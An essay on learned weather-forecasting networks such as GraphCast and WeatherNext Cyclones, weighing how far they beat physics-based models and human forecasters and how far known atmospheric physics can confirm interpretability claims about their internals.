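# Weather forecasting networks as a test of whether AI that outperforms experts can be understood

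## Weather forecasting by equations and by neural network

A weather forecast estimates the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at each place and height in the atmosphere some hours or days ahead. For about seventy years forecasters have computed these estimates with programs that solve the physical equations for moving air. Since 2022 researchers at technology companies and weather centres have developed a second method, which is to train neural networks on records of past weather. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an automatic procedure tunes until the outputs match examples. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) count it as a major milestone that such networks surpassed the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range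 Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leading equation-based forecast.

These networks learn their forecasting method in training, and it is stored in their parameters in a form that no one can read directly. The same is true of other AI systems, and it becomes a safety problem when a system outperforms the people who have to check it, because they may have an explanation of how it works but nothing to check it against. In weather forecasting, researchers can check such explanations against physics, since most of the laws of the atmosphere were known long before anyone trained a network on weather data. If a researcher proposes that a certain pattern inside a forecasting network represents a tropical cyclone, others can look up where the cyclones were and work out how air must move around one. The remaining questions are how much such comparisons establish and whether their lessons hold for AI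 in fields without such equations.

### Forecasting with equations

Around 1900 Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by applying the laws of physics to the observed state of the atmosphere and computing how it would change. This took decades to work, as Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) recount in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*. Lewis Fry Richardson tried a simplified version of the calculation with little success. The first computer run was at Princeton in 1950, and the first real-time forecast was in Stockholm in 1954, but computers were not fast enough for the full equations until the 1970s. A program that forecasts in this way is called a physics-based model.

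The equations come from classical physics. Newton's second law, written for a fluid on a rotating planet (the Navier–Stokes equations), gives the acceleration of the air from pressure differences, gravity, friction and the Coriolis force, which deflects moving air sideways because the Earth rotates. Conservation of mass means that if more air flows into a region than out of it, the mass of air there increases. The first law of thermodynamics gives the change in temperature when air expands, contracts or gains heat, and the ideal gas law relates pressure, density and temperature. Water must be tracked separately. Wind moves vapour, evaporation adds to it, and condensation removes it, releasing heat that can drive a storm.

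No one can solve this set exactly for the real atmosphere, so the model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and time into short steps. Each cell holds one value each for wind, temperature, pressure and humidity. From these and the values in neighbouring cells the program computes how fast each quantity is changing, and then updates it:

new value = old value + rate of change × length of the step

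Operational schemes are more complex than this line but work on the same principle. With a ten-minute step, a ten-day forecast takes 1,440 rounds. In 2015 Bauer and colleagues estimated that daily forecasting involved about half a billion grid points per step. Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, estimate that halving the horizontal spacing takes roughly eight times the computing power, because there are four times as many columns of cells and the smaller cells need steps half as long to keep the calculation stable.

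The grid cannot directly represent processes smaller than a cell. A thundercloud, for example, may be narrower than a cell, yet it moves a great deal of heat and water upward. Modellers therefore add approximate formulas, called parameterisations, which estimate the average effect of such a process on the cell from the cell's own average values. They do this for radiation, turbulence near the ground, the drag of hills and the growth of cloud droplets. Some of these formulas stay close to basic physics. Those for deep convection, the tall overturning motion in thunderstorms, do so much less, and Bauer and colleagues note that they depend critically on the grid spacing. Claims about a cyclone's clouds therefore often rest on approximations that modellers still revise, unlike claims about the winds around it, which can rest on settled physical law.

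Even so, the method has improved steadily. Forecasts for three to ten days ahead gained about one day of lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks) per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Meteorologists use the term "skill" for accuracy measured against a reference, such as long-term averages. Small errors in the starting state still grow as the simulation runs, so centres also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, and estimate the uncertainty from how much the forecasts differ.

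### Reanalysis and ERA5

A physics-based model needs a value in every grid cell before it can start, but observations from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites are irregular and contain errors. Satellites also measure radiation, from which temperature or humidity has to be inferred. Forecast centres fill the gaps by data assimilation. They start with a short forecast from the previous cycle, called the first guess, which covers a window of perhaps twelve hours. They compare it with every observation in the window, then search for an adjusted state from which the model would run closer to the observations, giving less weight to sources with larger likely errors. The result, called the analysis, is the centre's best estimate of the weather at that moment and the starting point for the next forecast.

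A reanalysis applies the same procedure to the past, using one version of the model and decades of archived observations. ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF produced with its own forecast model, is the usual training set for neural networks that forecast weather. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) describes it as an estimate of past states that combines a model with historic observations, which is more exact than calling it a record of past weather.

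Every value in ERA5 combines measurement and simulation, in proportions that vary from place to place. Where observations are dense, they determine the state of the atmosphere. Over the tropical East Pacific, where Bauer and colleagues point to a shortage of wind observations, the model supplies more of the wind data. ERA5 therefore also reflects the model's physical laws. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, note that the core of the model behind ERA5 directly enforces hydrostatic balance, the near equality between the weight of the air and the upward push of pressure, before the observations adjust the result. The limits of the model's grid affect the data too. For the seven rapidly strengthening tropical cyclones that Gu and Last examined, the minimum pressures in ERA5 were more than 40 hectopascals higher than the best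 measurements, a large error when pressure at sea level averages about 1,013.

A network that trains on ERA5 inherits all of this, which is why Shipway and colleagues describe most such networks as an indirect blend of data science and physics-based modelling. The dependence continues in daily use, since the network's forecast usually starts from an analysis that a physics-based model helped to make. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) warns that if physics-based modelling deteriorates, the networks' data, starting states and benchmarks will deteriorate too. Some groups are trying to remove the dependence by training on observations alone, but coverage is sparse and instruments differ in accuracy. The dependence also complicates comparisons between networks and physics, because a network's agreement with a physical law may come from the model used to make its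 training data.

### Forecasting with a trained network

A learned forecaster is a neural network trained on past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere. Researchers have examined the internals of Google DeepMind's GraphCast more than those of any other learned forecaster. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Willson and colleagues, 2022) describes the network's design.

The network takes as input two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, which give it the current weather and its recent change. Each state covers the globe on a grid of 0.25 degrees, about 28 kilometres at the equator. It includes temperature, humidity, the two components of horizontal wind, vertical motion and geopotential (a measure of the height at which a given pressure occurs) at each of 37 levels. With five more quantities for the surface, each state has 227 values at each of roughly a million grid points.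 The network also receives the incoming solar radiation, the terrain and the time.

The first part of the network, the encoder, gathers the values around each of 40,962 points, called nodes, and turns them into 512 numbers per node. The nodes form a mesh over the globe. The designers built the mesh by starting with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces, and splitting every triangle into four, six times. They kept the connections from every round, so some nodes have links thousands of kilometres long as well as links to their near neighbours.

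The network then runs 16 rounds of message passing. In each round, a small neural network computes a message for every link from the numbers stored at its two ends and on the link itself. Each node adds up its incoming messages, a second small network computes a correction from this sum and the node's own list of 512 numbers, and the node adds the correction to its list. Through the long links, conditions over the Pacific can affect nodes over Europe within a few rounds. After the last round, a decoder converts the lists into the predicted change in each weather quantity over the next six hours on the original grid. The program adds these changes to the current state.

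For a longer forecast, the program feeds its result back in as input. Forty passes produce a ten-day forecast in less than a minute.

Training set all of GraphCast's 36.7 million parameters. Using about forty years of ERA5 data, it repeatedly compared the network's forecasts with the states that followed and adjusted each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Nobody supplied an equation of motion, a Coriolis force or a rule that mass stays constant. If GraphCast contains anything that functions like those laws, training produced it because it reduced the error.

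Higgs (2026), a researcher at the University of Reading, points out that physics-based models and neural networks often take in and produce the same gridded fields, and that both move the weather forward step by step. Their intermediate values are different. After any step, a physics-based model has temperatures, winds and humidities at known places in its memory, whereas GraphCast's nodes hold 21 million numbers without names or units after its eighth round of calculation.

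Other learned forecasters follow the same broad plan of encoding, processing and decoding. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, uses a transformer, a design that combines information from different locations using weights computed from their contents. Aurora, from Microsoft, is a much larger transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. ECMWF has built a learned forecaster called AIFS, and a version of it, AIFS-CRPS, produces ensembles.

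### Terms for what lies inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what the numbers inside a network stand for and how the network computes with them. Researchers developed its methods mainly on language models, the networks behind chatbots. MacMillan and Ouellette applied several of these methods to GraphCast.

The list of 512 numbers at a node is that node's hidden state. Single entries seldom have one meaning. In a small version of GraphCast, Tempest and colleagues found that entry 464 contributed strongly both to a pattern that followed pressure waves in the middle latitudes and to a pattern that followed humidity. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the hidden state. Each direction combines the 512 entries in fixed proportions, and the feature's activation at a node is how much of that combination the node contains. The idea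 that a given direction represents tropical cyclones, for example, is still a hypothesis after researchers have labeled it that way.

Researchers use a probe to test whether a network's hidden states contain information they have chosen in advance. The probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict labels from the hidden states. The labels come from outside the network, for example from a catalogue of past cyclone locations. If the probe predicts the labels well on new examples, the hidden states contain the information, though the network may not use it.

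A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary during the same training. MacMillan and Ouellette found a cyclone feature using a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 dictionary entries, of which at most 32 could be active at any node. This limit is meant to make the features easier to interpret, because each one should then be active only where the thing it represents is present. A person still has to look at when and where each feature is active and decide what to call it.

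An intervention changes the hidden state while the network runs. A researcher might double the activation of a supposed cyclone feature after the eighth round, change nothing else, let the network finish, and compare the new forecast with the original. If the new forecast has a deeper storm, and an equally large change in an unrelated direction does not have this effect, the network's forecast of that storm depends on the feature.

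These methods support claims of different strength. A probe alone can support only a claim of *correspondence*, that a feature matches some physical quantity. A successful intervention can support a claim of *use*, that the network relies on the feature when it makes a forecast. The strongest claim, *computation*, gives the steps by which the network turns input into forecast, and an intervention can succeed without revealing them.

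### The argument for weather as a test case

Developers of interpretability methods need cases in which they already know the right answer, and they often have to construct them. *Introducing PIRAMID*, the announcement of a physics-informed research programme, describes plans for synthetic datasets with "built-in ground truth". Weather forecasting seems to provide such cases in networks that were built for practical use and that outperform the experts' own tools.

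Parts of this reasoning are in print. MacMillan and Ouellette ask whether the abstractions inside GraphCast correspond to those of physics, and expect both trust in the forecasts and their scientific value to depend on the answer. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) takes the question to air pollution, where the matter for comparison is the known chemistry of the air. Neither draws a conclusion about AI in general, so the full argument has to be a reconstruction. It has five premises:

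1. Learned forecasters exceed the experts: they forecast better than the models that experts built.
2. Experts know the mechanisms of the domain, in this case the atmosphere.
3. Researchers can compare claims about the inside of a learned forecaster with those mechanisms.
4. The comparison shows whether a claim about the network is right.
5. The verdict on a method of interpretation carries over to domains where nobody has such knowledge.

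Whether the first premise holds depends on which forecasts and measures one counts. The second is better supported for the large-scale movement of air than for clouds and convection. Even where it holds, knowing how the atmosphere works is different from knowing why a network predicts it so well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) starts from the observation that the sources of the networks' accuracy remain unclear. The third premise requires matching a network's unlabelled hidden states to physical quantities such as wind, and those matches can be wrong.

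Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, list three things a forecasting network might have learned to do. It might merely interpolate among situations in the training data, implicitly solve the known equations, or encode a new representation of physics. Comparison with textbook physics is most informative if the network solves the known equations. If it interpolates, it could contain a feature that tracks cyclones simply because past cyclones resembled one another, and that feature would still pass a check against the storm catalogue. If it encodes a new representation, a correct account of the network could fail the comparison because it matches nothing in the textbook. Gu and Last report a small-scale example in GraphCast, where a feature tied to the model's mesh has no recognisable physical meaning but matters for forecast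 accuracy.

The first premise is also in tension with the fourth. If a network beats the experts by using relationships they have not discovered, a possibility that Tempest and colleagues raise, then the experts' knowledge is least able to check the part of the network that makes it better than they are. If it beats them for a more ordinary reason, such as avoiding the approximations in older models, known physics may account for most of what it does, but the case is then less like the one that worries safety researchers.

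The fifth premise requires a different sort of evidence. A method could pass every test on GraphCast because of features particular to weather: the hidden states lie on a map, the main patterns are large and recur every season, and labelled catalogues of storms exist. A network that writes software or plans research has none of these features. To apply the verdict to such a network, one would need to show that the method's success did not depend on them.

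## In what sense the networks beat experts

The argument's first premise, that networks outperform experts, can mean several things. A network might forecast better than the physics-based models that experts built, or better than the people who issue official forecasts. It might also use something about the atmosphere that experts do not understand. Almost all the published evidence comes from comparisons with physics-based models.

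### Everyday weather

The early results show how often the networks beat ECMWF's models, but not by how much. GraphCast's designers reported in 2023 that it had lower errors than ECMWF's high-resolution model on 90% of 1,380 test targets, each a combination of weather quantity, height and lead time. A year later GenCast, a Google DeepMind network that produces ensembles, outperformed ECMWF's ensemble 97.2% of the time, according to Techyes' *Ai weather forecast model google deepmind gencast* (2024). Newer networks have since overtaken GraphCast and GenCast.

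A comparison under the World Meteorological Organization gives a better idea of the margin. Eleven institutions, most of them national weather services, contributed ten-day forecasts from 122 starting dates in 2024, a year outside most of the networks' training data. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) scored the forecasts on temperature about 5.5 kilometres above the ground, using the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error). Canada, Japan and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had each built a network on GraphCast's design. All three networks scored about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model, which beat the other centres' physics-based models, and ECMWF's own network did better. A weather service can therefore apparently overtake its own physics-based model on this measure by adopting a published network design.

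However, the score favours smooth forecasts. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place has one error where the storm occurred and another where it was predicted, and blurring the forecast reduces both. The China Meteorological Administration's network had the lowest errors of all beyond day seven, and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues attribute this to the network removing variations that are too hard to predict. By day ten, every machine-learning forecaster in the comparison produced winds with too little variation at scales below about 2,000 kilometres.

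Ensembles allow a fairer test, because a system can show uncertainty through the spread of its forecasts instead of blurring a single one. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole set of forecasts with what happened and penalises both error and misplaced confidence. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) used this score to compare WeatherNext Cyclones, a newer Google DeepMind network, with ECMWF's ensemble on the weather of 2023. The network did better on 99.2% of the combinations of quantity, height and lead time, out to 15 days. The average gain in lead time was 16 hours for one-day forecasts and 30 hours for seven-day forecasts.

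### Tropical cyclones

Cyclones are a harder test, because a forecast has to get both the track and the intensity (the maximum sustained wind) right. Learned forecasters were good at tracks early on. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* reported that *Pangu-Weather*'s five-day track error averaged 196 kilometres for 88 storms in 2018, against 272 kilometres for ECMWF's high-resolution model. Intensity was much harder, since ERA5's coarse grid blurs a cyclone's strongest winds.

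WeatherNext Cyclones was also trained on an international archive in which experts have recorded the position, winds and size of nearly 5,000 past storms. It learned to predict these records along with the usual weather maps. Its skill on cyclones therefore comes partly from the expert judgement that went into the archive.

For storms in 2023 and 2024, Alet and colleagues found that the network's average five-day track error was 230 kilometres, against 370 for ECMWF's ensemble and 335 for GenCast. The network was as accurate at five days as ECMWF's ensemble was at about 3.75 days, a gain of just over 30 hours. They compared its intensity forecasts with those of HAFS, NOAA's regional hurricane model, which has a far finer grid. The network's average error was smaller at every lead time, by 3.75 knots (about 7 km/h) at three days, though the difference was statistically significant only between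 half a day and three and a quarter days.

The network also improved forecasts of rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. The score is the number of correct predictions divided by the total of correct predictions, misses and false alarms. The network scored 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models. A score of 0.5 still means one miss or false alarm for every correct prediction.

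Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced the release of the model's code and parameters on 6 August, so outside researchers can now run it and examine its hidden states. A group under Brian Tang at the University at Albany has published an independent evaluation in *Geophysical Research Letters*. According to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), the group checked forecasts for 385 tropical cyclones worldwide from June 2022 to May 2026. The network beat NOAA's official hurricane models overall at each lead time from one to five days. It was at least as reliable as existing tools at predicting rapid intensification, with fewer false alarms.

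The Albany group also found that the network tended to underestimate storms' peak strength and that its accuracy varied between ocean basins. Its range of forecasts was too narrow, so the real storm fell outside it more often than it should have. Alet and colleagues had found a milder form of this overconfidence in their own intensity forecasts. They had also used 2022 storms to choose the model's design, which may make the earliest part of the Albany sample a slightly too easy test.

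Most other networks still forecast intensity poorly. Yang, Chen and Nie (2026) found that physics-based models still did better and that the networks underestimated intensity at all lead times, though by less than in 2024. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that ECMWF's network AIFS did worse in the 2025 hurricane season than a simple estimate from past averages.

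ECMWF attributes the networks' weak storms partly to the coarse grid and partly to training. In ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, one version of the network went through rollout, a training stage in which it repeatedly takes its own forecast as input and learns to reduce the errors that build up. Its track forecasts improved, but its storms were far too weak. A version with additional training but no rollout kept most of the improvement in tracks, roughly matched the physics-based model on intensity, and beat it beyond 36 hours. Developers can therefore remove much of the weakness by changing the training, even on the same coarse grid.

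They can also correct the forecast afterwards. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second machine-learning system that learns AIFS's typical errors and adjusts its intensity forecasts. Lowry reports that this cut the error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms, though so far it works only for the single forecast, not the ensemble.

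### Human forecasters

Nobody forecasts the global atmosphere without computer models. A hurricane specialist starts from the output of many models, judges which to trust that day and adjusts the result. The accuracy of official forecasts therefore reflects both people and simulations, so there is no purely human score to compare a network with.

The clearest comparison is with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), part of NOAA. Lowry published forecast errors for the 2026 season up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, Google DeepMind's model had smaller track errors than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. It was ahead at most lead times for the second year running. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. The best intensity forecasts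 came from HCCA, a consensus method that combines several models and corrects their biases.

However, the official forecast is not an independent benchmark, because the NHC began using the DeepMind model in its forecasts in 2025 (Meszaros 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The forecasters could see the network's track before they issued their own, so the 30% gap shows how much accuracy they lost by departing from it. They would probably have done worse without the network, in which case the 30% understates its advantage over the way they worked before.

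Official practice also inflates the gap. NHC forecasters prefer to change a forecast track gradually, even at some loss of accuracy, because officials plan evacuations around it. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the DeepMind model had by far the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts shifted far more from one to the next than the official ones did.

The Albany result is also more modest than the 30% figure. The group found that, over four years and all ocean basins, the network was about as accurate as professional forecasters at lead times beyond one day. Lowry's largest gap comes from an unfinished season and from a lead time that only long-lived storms reach. Together, the two results suggest that the network clearly beats forecasters on track and roughly matches them on intensity.

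Forecasters gain most by combining the network with their existing models. Alet and colleagues averaged it into the NHC's consensus forecasts, using weights they fitted to 2022 storms. This reduced track errors by 28% on average and intensity errors by 6%. At long lead times, the existing consensus predicted intensity better than the network alone, but adding the network still improved it at lead times up to five days. The other models in the consensus therefore contain information about intensity that the network lacks.

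Weather centres use the networks alongside physics-based models. ECMWF runs its network, AIFS, operationally. NOAA has its own GraphCast-type network, and its hurricane specialists also consult DeepMind's forecasts. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues explain that the networks cannot yet replace physics-based models because they produce only some of the quantities a weather service needs. ECMWF, the UK Met Office and Canada's weather service have built hybrids in which a network's forecast steers the large-scale flow of a physics-based model, which supplies the detail.

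### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The best-known evidence against the networks is a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, in which Zhang and colleagues compared learned forecasters with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded every ERA5 value for that place and month between 1979 and 2017, and they defined cold and wind records in the same way. They scored the forecasts on the occasions when a record occurred. The networks underestimated how often records would fall and by how much, especially for heat, and ECMWF's model did better.

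In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who include the first study's lead author, then tested how far this finding depended on the scoring. They used forecasts for all land outside Antarctica, with 708 starting times in 2022 and lead times from one to ten days. They reproduced the original result with the original score. They also measured the share of actual records that each model missed and the share of its predicted records that were false alarms.

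| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false alarms | Cold: missed | Cold: false alarms | Wind: missed | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF high-resolution | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

The physics-based model missed fewer records of every type. For heat, this was partly because it predicted too many records, about 1.5 times as many as occurred, while GraphCast predicted 0.6 times as many. Two-thirds of the heat records that the physics-based model predicted did not happen.

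The networks make cautious forecasts because they are trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the weather so far leaves a 30% chance of 42 °C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 36 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 37.8 °C. If the record is 40 °C, a network trained this way will not predict a new record, even if its forecast accurately reflects the 30% chance. A physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes predict 42 °C.

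Whether this counts against the network depends on the score. With the same 40 °C record, a forecast of 39 °C is a miss if the temperature reaches 41 °C, and a forecast of 41 °C is a false alarm if it reaches only 39 °C. Both have an ordinary squared error of 4. Zhang and colleagues scored only occasions when a record fell, so their score counts the miss as 4 and ignores the false alarm. A forecaster can do well on it by predicting extremes too often, a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that counts only the part of the squared error above the record, which is 1 for the miss and 3 for the false alarm. On that score the ranking reversed at longer lead times, and the physics-based model did considerably worse than all three networks.

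Both scores involve a choice about how to weigh misses against false alarms, and a city that fears a deadly heatwave may prefer three false alarms to one miss. The same team therefore also recalibrated each model's forecasts by converting them into probabilities based on how that model's past forecasts had turned out. Most of the difference then disappeared, and all the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about coming records, though Pangu-Weather's consistently contained the least.

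*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. It tested WeatherNext 2, a relative of the cyclone model, and an operational version of GenCast against ECMWF's ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Forecasts were judged by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. A standard statistical correction of ECMWF's ensemble improved its score by 14%. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

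The size of this lead depends on which dataset one treats as the true temperature, because each network had learned the peculiarities of its own training data. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, on which both networks had trained. That analysis contained about 796,000 cases of record heat in 2022 and ERA5 contained about 623,000, but only 317,000 cases appeared in both. The two networks lost much of their advantage when judged by ERA5, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier score for records at three days. An older version of GenCast that had trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble in 2020 when judged by ERA5, but did worst of all when judged by the operational analysis.

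Weather stations provide a more independent check, although their readings also feed into both datasets. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Wessel and colleagues therefore make a good case that the best networks now forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble did in 2022, by closer to 10 to 20% than 24%, though they tested only one year and one variable. No comparable ensemble test has overturned the original finding for record wind, where all three networks in the table missed at least 90% of cases. These results also don't establish how a network handles storms stronger than any in its training data.

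### What experts do not understand

There is much less evidence that the networks exceed expert understanding. The best candidate is WeatherNext Cyclones, which forecasts cyclone intensity accurately without a grid fine enough to resolve the storm's core, something meteorologists had thought necessary. Google DeepMind reports that a smaller version with a 111-kilometre grid also performs well, and calls the reason an open research question. Alet and colleagues infer that coarse weather data contain more information about intensity than experts had recognised.

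Experts underestimated what coarse data could do, but the network may not have found any new physics. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* describes how, for Typhoon Saola in 2023, a lightweight statistical model recovered much of the skill in forecasting maximum wind from the coarse fields around the storm. If such a small model can do this, the network may rely on statistical links between a storm and its surroundings that meteorologists could find and explain. Forecast scores cannot show whether it does, because they measure only its output.

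The evidence supports a narrow use of "superhuman". A learned forecaster is superhuman at a task if it is more accurate than the best forecast that experts produce with physics-based models and their own judgement. The task must specify the quantity being forecast, the lead time and the score. By that standard, the best networks are superhuman at forecasting large-scale weather and cyclone tracks. Their advantage is roughly a day of lead time, about what physics-based forecasting used to gain in a decade. They are also ahead on record heat, and about level with the official forecasters on cyclone intensity.

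An extra day of warning is valuable to anyone in a hurricane's path, but it is a small advantage over experts. They can match the network's accuracy by waiting a day, and within two weeks they can check any of its forecasts against the actual weather. The networks are therefore a mild case of AI that outperforms experts, and they are much easier to check than a system whose results no expert could reproduce or verify.

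## What known physics can and cannot confirm about a network

According to premises two to four of the argument, experts can check an explanation of a network against what they know about the atmosphere. How well this works depends on which part of physics they use, since some parts are far more certain than others. It also depends on what experts can infer about a forecasting program from a law about the atmosphere.

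### How certain the physics is

Conservation of mass is the most certain law. For data on surfaces of constant pressure, MacMillan and Ouellette write it as

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂ω/∂p = 0

Here u and v are the eastward and northward winds, and ω is the rate at which the pressure on a parcel of air changes as it rises or sinks. Each term is the rate at which one of these quantities changes with distance or pressure. If the horizontal wind carries more air out of a region than into it, air must arrive from above or below.

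The law also applies to the atmosphere as a whole. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026), a set of physical tests for learned forecasters, calculates the total mass of dry air from the surface pressure and the water vapour above each point. This total should not change over ten days. In GraphCast's forecasts for 2020, it fell by about 0.003% a day, equivalent to about 0.03 hectopascals of surface pressure worldwide. The drift in ECMWF's physics-based forecasts was a tenth as large.

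Hydrostatic balance comes next. It states that pressure falls with height at a rate set by the weight of the air:

∂p/∂z = −ρg

where p is pressure, z height, ρ the density of the air and g the acceleration due to gravity. Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance to Improve Global ML Weather Prediction*, call it the most fundamental and best satisfied balance in atmospheric dynamics. It holds very closely for circulations wider than about 20 kilometres, though not inside a violent updraught. Forecast data come on pressure levels, so testers use a version for the layer between two of them, here 850 and 500 hectopascals:

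Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = R × T × ln(850/500)

Φ is geopotential (height times g), R is the gas constant for dry air (287 joules per kilogram per kelvin), and T is the layer's average temperature with a small correction for moisture. Warming this layer by 1 °C makes it about 15.5 metres thicker. A forecast that warms the layer without thickening it is physically wrong, regardless of the actual weather. ERA5 itself satisfies the relation only approximately, because the observations push its fields out of balance by the equivalent of about 0.1 °C.

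Geostrophic balance is a rougher approximation. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid model* is one of several recent works to derive it from the equation of motion: *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model to capture physical balances* (2026) drops friction, change over time and the wind's transport of its own momentum. Only the pressure force and the Coriolis force remain, and they must cancel. This fixes the wind:

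u = −(g/f) × ∂Z/∂y  and  v = (g/f) × ∂Z/∂x,  with f = 2Ω sin(latitude)

Z is the height of a pressure surface and Ω is the Earth's rotation rate. Suppose that at 45 degrees north a pressure surface drops by 60 metres over 500 kilometres towards the north. There f is about 0.000103 per second, so the wind is

9.81 × 60 ÷ (0.000103 × 500,000) ≈ 11.4 metres per second

and it blows from the west. The Rossby number, which is the wind speed divided by f times the distance, gives a rough idea of the error. Here it is about 0.2, so the neglected terms may amount to a fifth of the Coriolis force. The stretched-grid study applied its test only where the number was below 0.1. At 10 degrees north the same slope would imply a wind of 46 metres per second, which is absurd, and Kasteleyn and colleagues leave out everything closer to the equator than that.

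Together, the two balances connect temperature to wind. If the layer in the earlier example is 4 °C colder at the northern end of the 500 kilometres, it is about 60 metres thinner there, and the west wind at its top must be about 11 metres per second stronger than at its base. Meteorologists call this relation thermal wind balance. It follows mathematically from the other two balances, so a forecast that satisfies both will also satisfy it, although *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) counts it as an independent test.

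Theories of waves and storms are less certain than the physical laws behind them, because they are derived for simplified atmospheres. Experts who agree on the laws can still disagree about what they imply. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) recount one such case in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*. In 1969 Jule Charney and colleagues repeatedly put correct temperatures into a simple global model and found that the winds moved towards their correct values at all latitudes, although this required very accurate temperatures near the equator. In 2000 Halem and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more detailed NASA model and found that the accuracy needed in the tropics was unrealistic.

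The approximate formulas for clouds and turbulence are the least certain. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2001 climate scientists could not say whether changes in clouds would add to global warming or reduce it. They are now confident that these changes will add to it, partly because of better formulas for low cloud, but climate models still differ widely in how much ice their clouds contain. If a network disagrees with one of these formulas, the formula may be wrong.

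### Laws for the air and methods in the network

These laws describe the atmosphere, not GraphCast, which could produce an 11-metre-per-second wind above that 60-metre slope in several ways. It might calculate the slope and multiply by g/f. It might have stored, in compressed form, the winds that went with similar slopes in the past. Or it might not use the slope at all. GraphCast's input already contains heights and winds in near balance, so if it moved both patterns east at the same speed, they would stay in near balance without any calculation linking them.

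Physics-based models add up the forces in each grid cell, and geostrophic balance emerges as the air responds, without the model setting the wind to its geostrophic value. Finding this balance in a forecast therefore reveals little about the method that produced it, even when that method is written down.

Of the three hypotheses that Beylich and colleagues list (interpolation, implicit solution of the known equations, a new representation of physics), the second needs some care. A physics-based model with a ten-minute step takes 36 steps to cover six hours, whereas GraphCast uses 16 rounds of message passing. GraphCast can't be repeating the model's arithmetic step for step, so "solving the known equations" has to mean that the same quantities affect one another in the same proportions. On that reading the hypotheses predict different results:

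| Hypothesis | Weather unlike the training data | Changes to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Errors grow with distance from the nearest past cases, and physical relations break down | Effects become erratic outside familiar combinations |
| Known equations | The forecast responds as the equations require, even to weather that could not occur | Changing a textbook quantity, such as a height slope, changes the forecast by the calculated amount |
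| New representation | The forecast responds as the equations require | Effects are consistent, but the quantities match nothing in a textbook |

Tests on unfamiliar weather can thus provide evidence against interpolation, but only studying the network's hidden state can distinguish between the other two methods. Poor forecasts of record heat may also have a simpler cause than interpolation, because training on squared error produces cautious forecasts whatever method the network uses. A network could also combine methods, for instance by following the known equations for large-scale winds and interpolating for rain.

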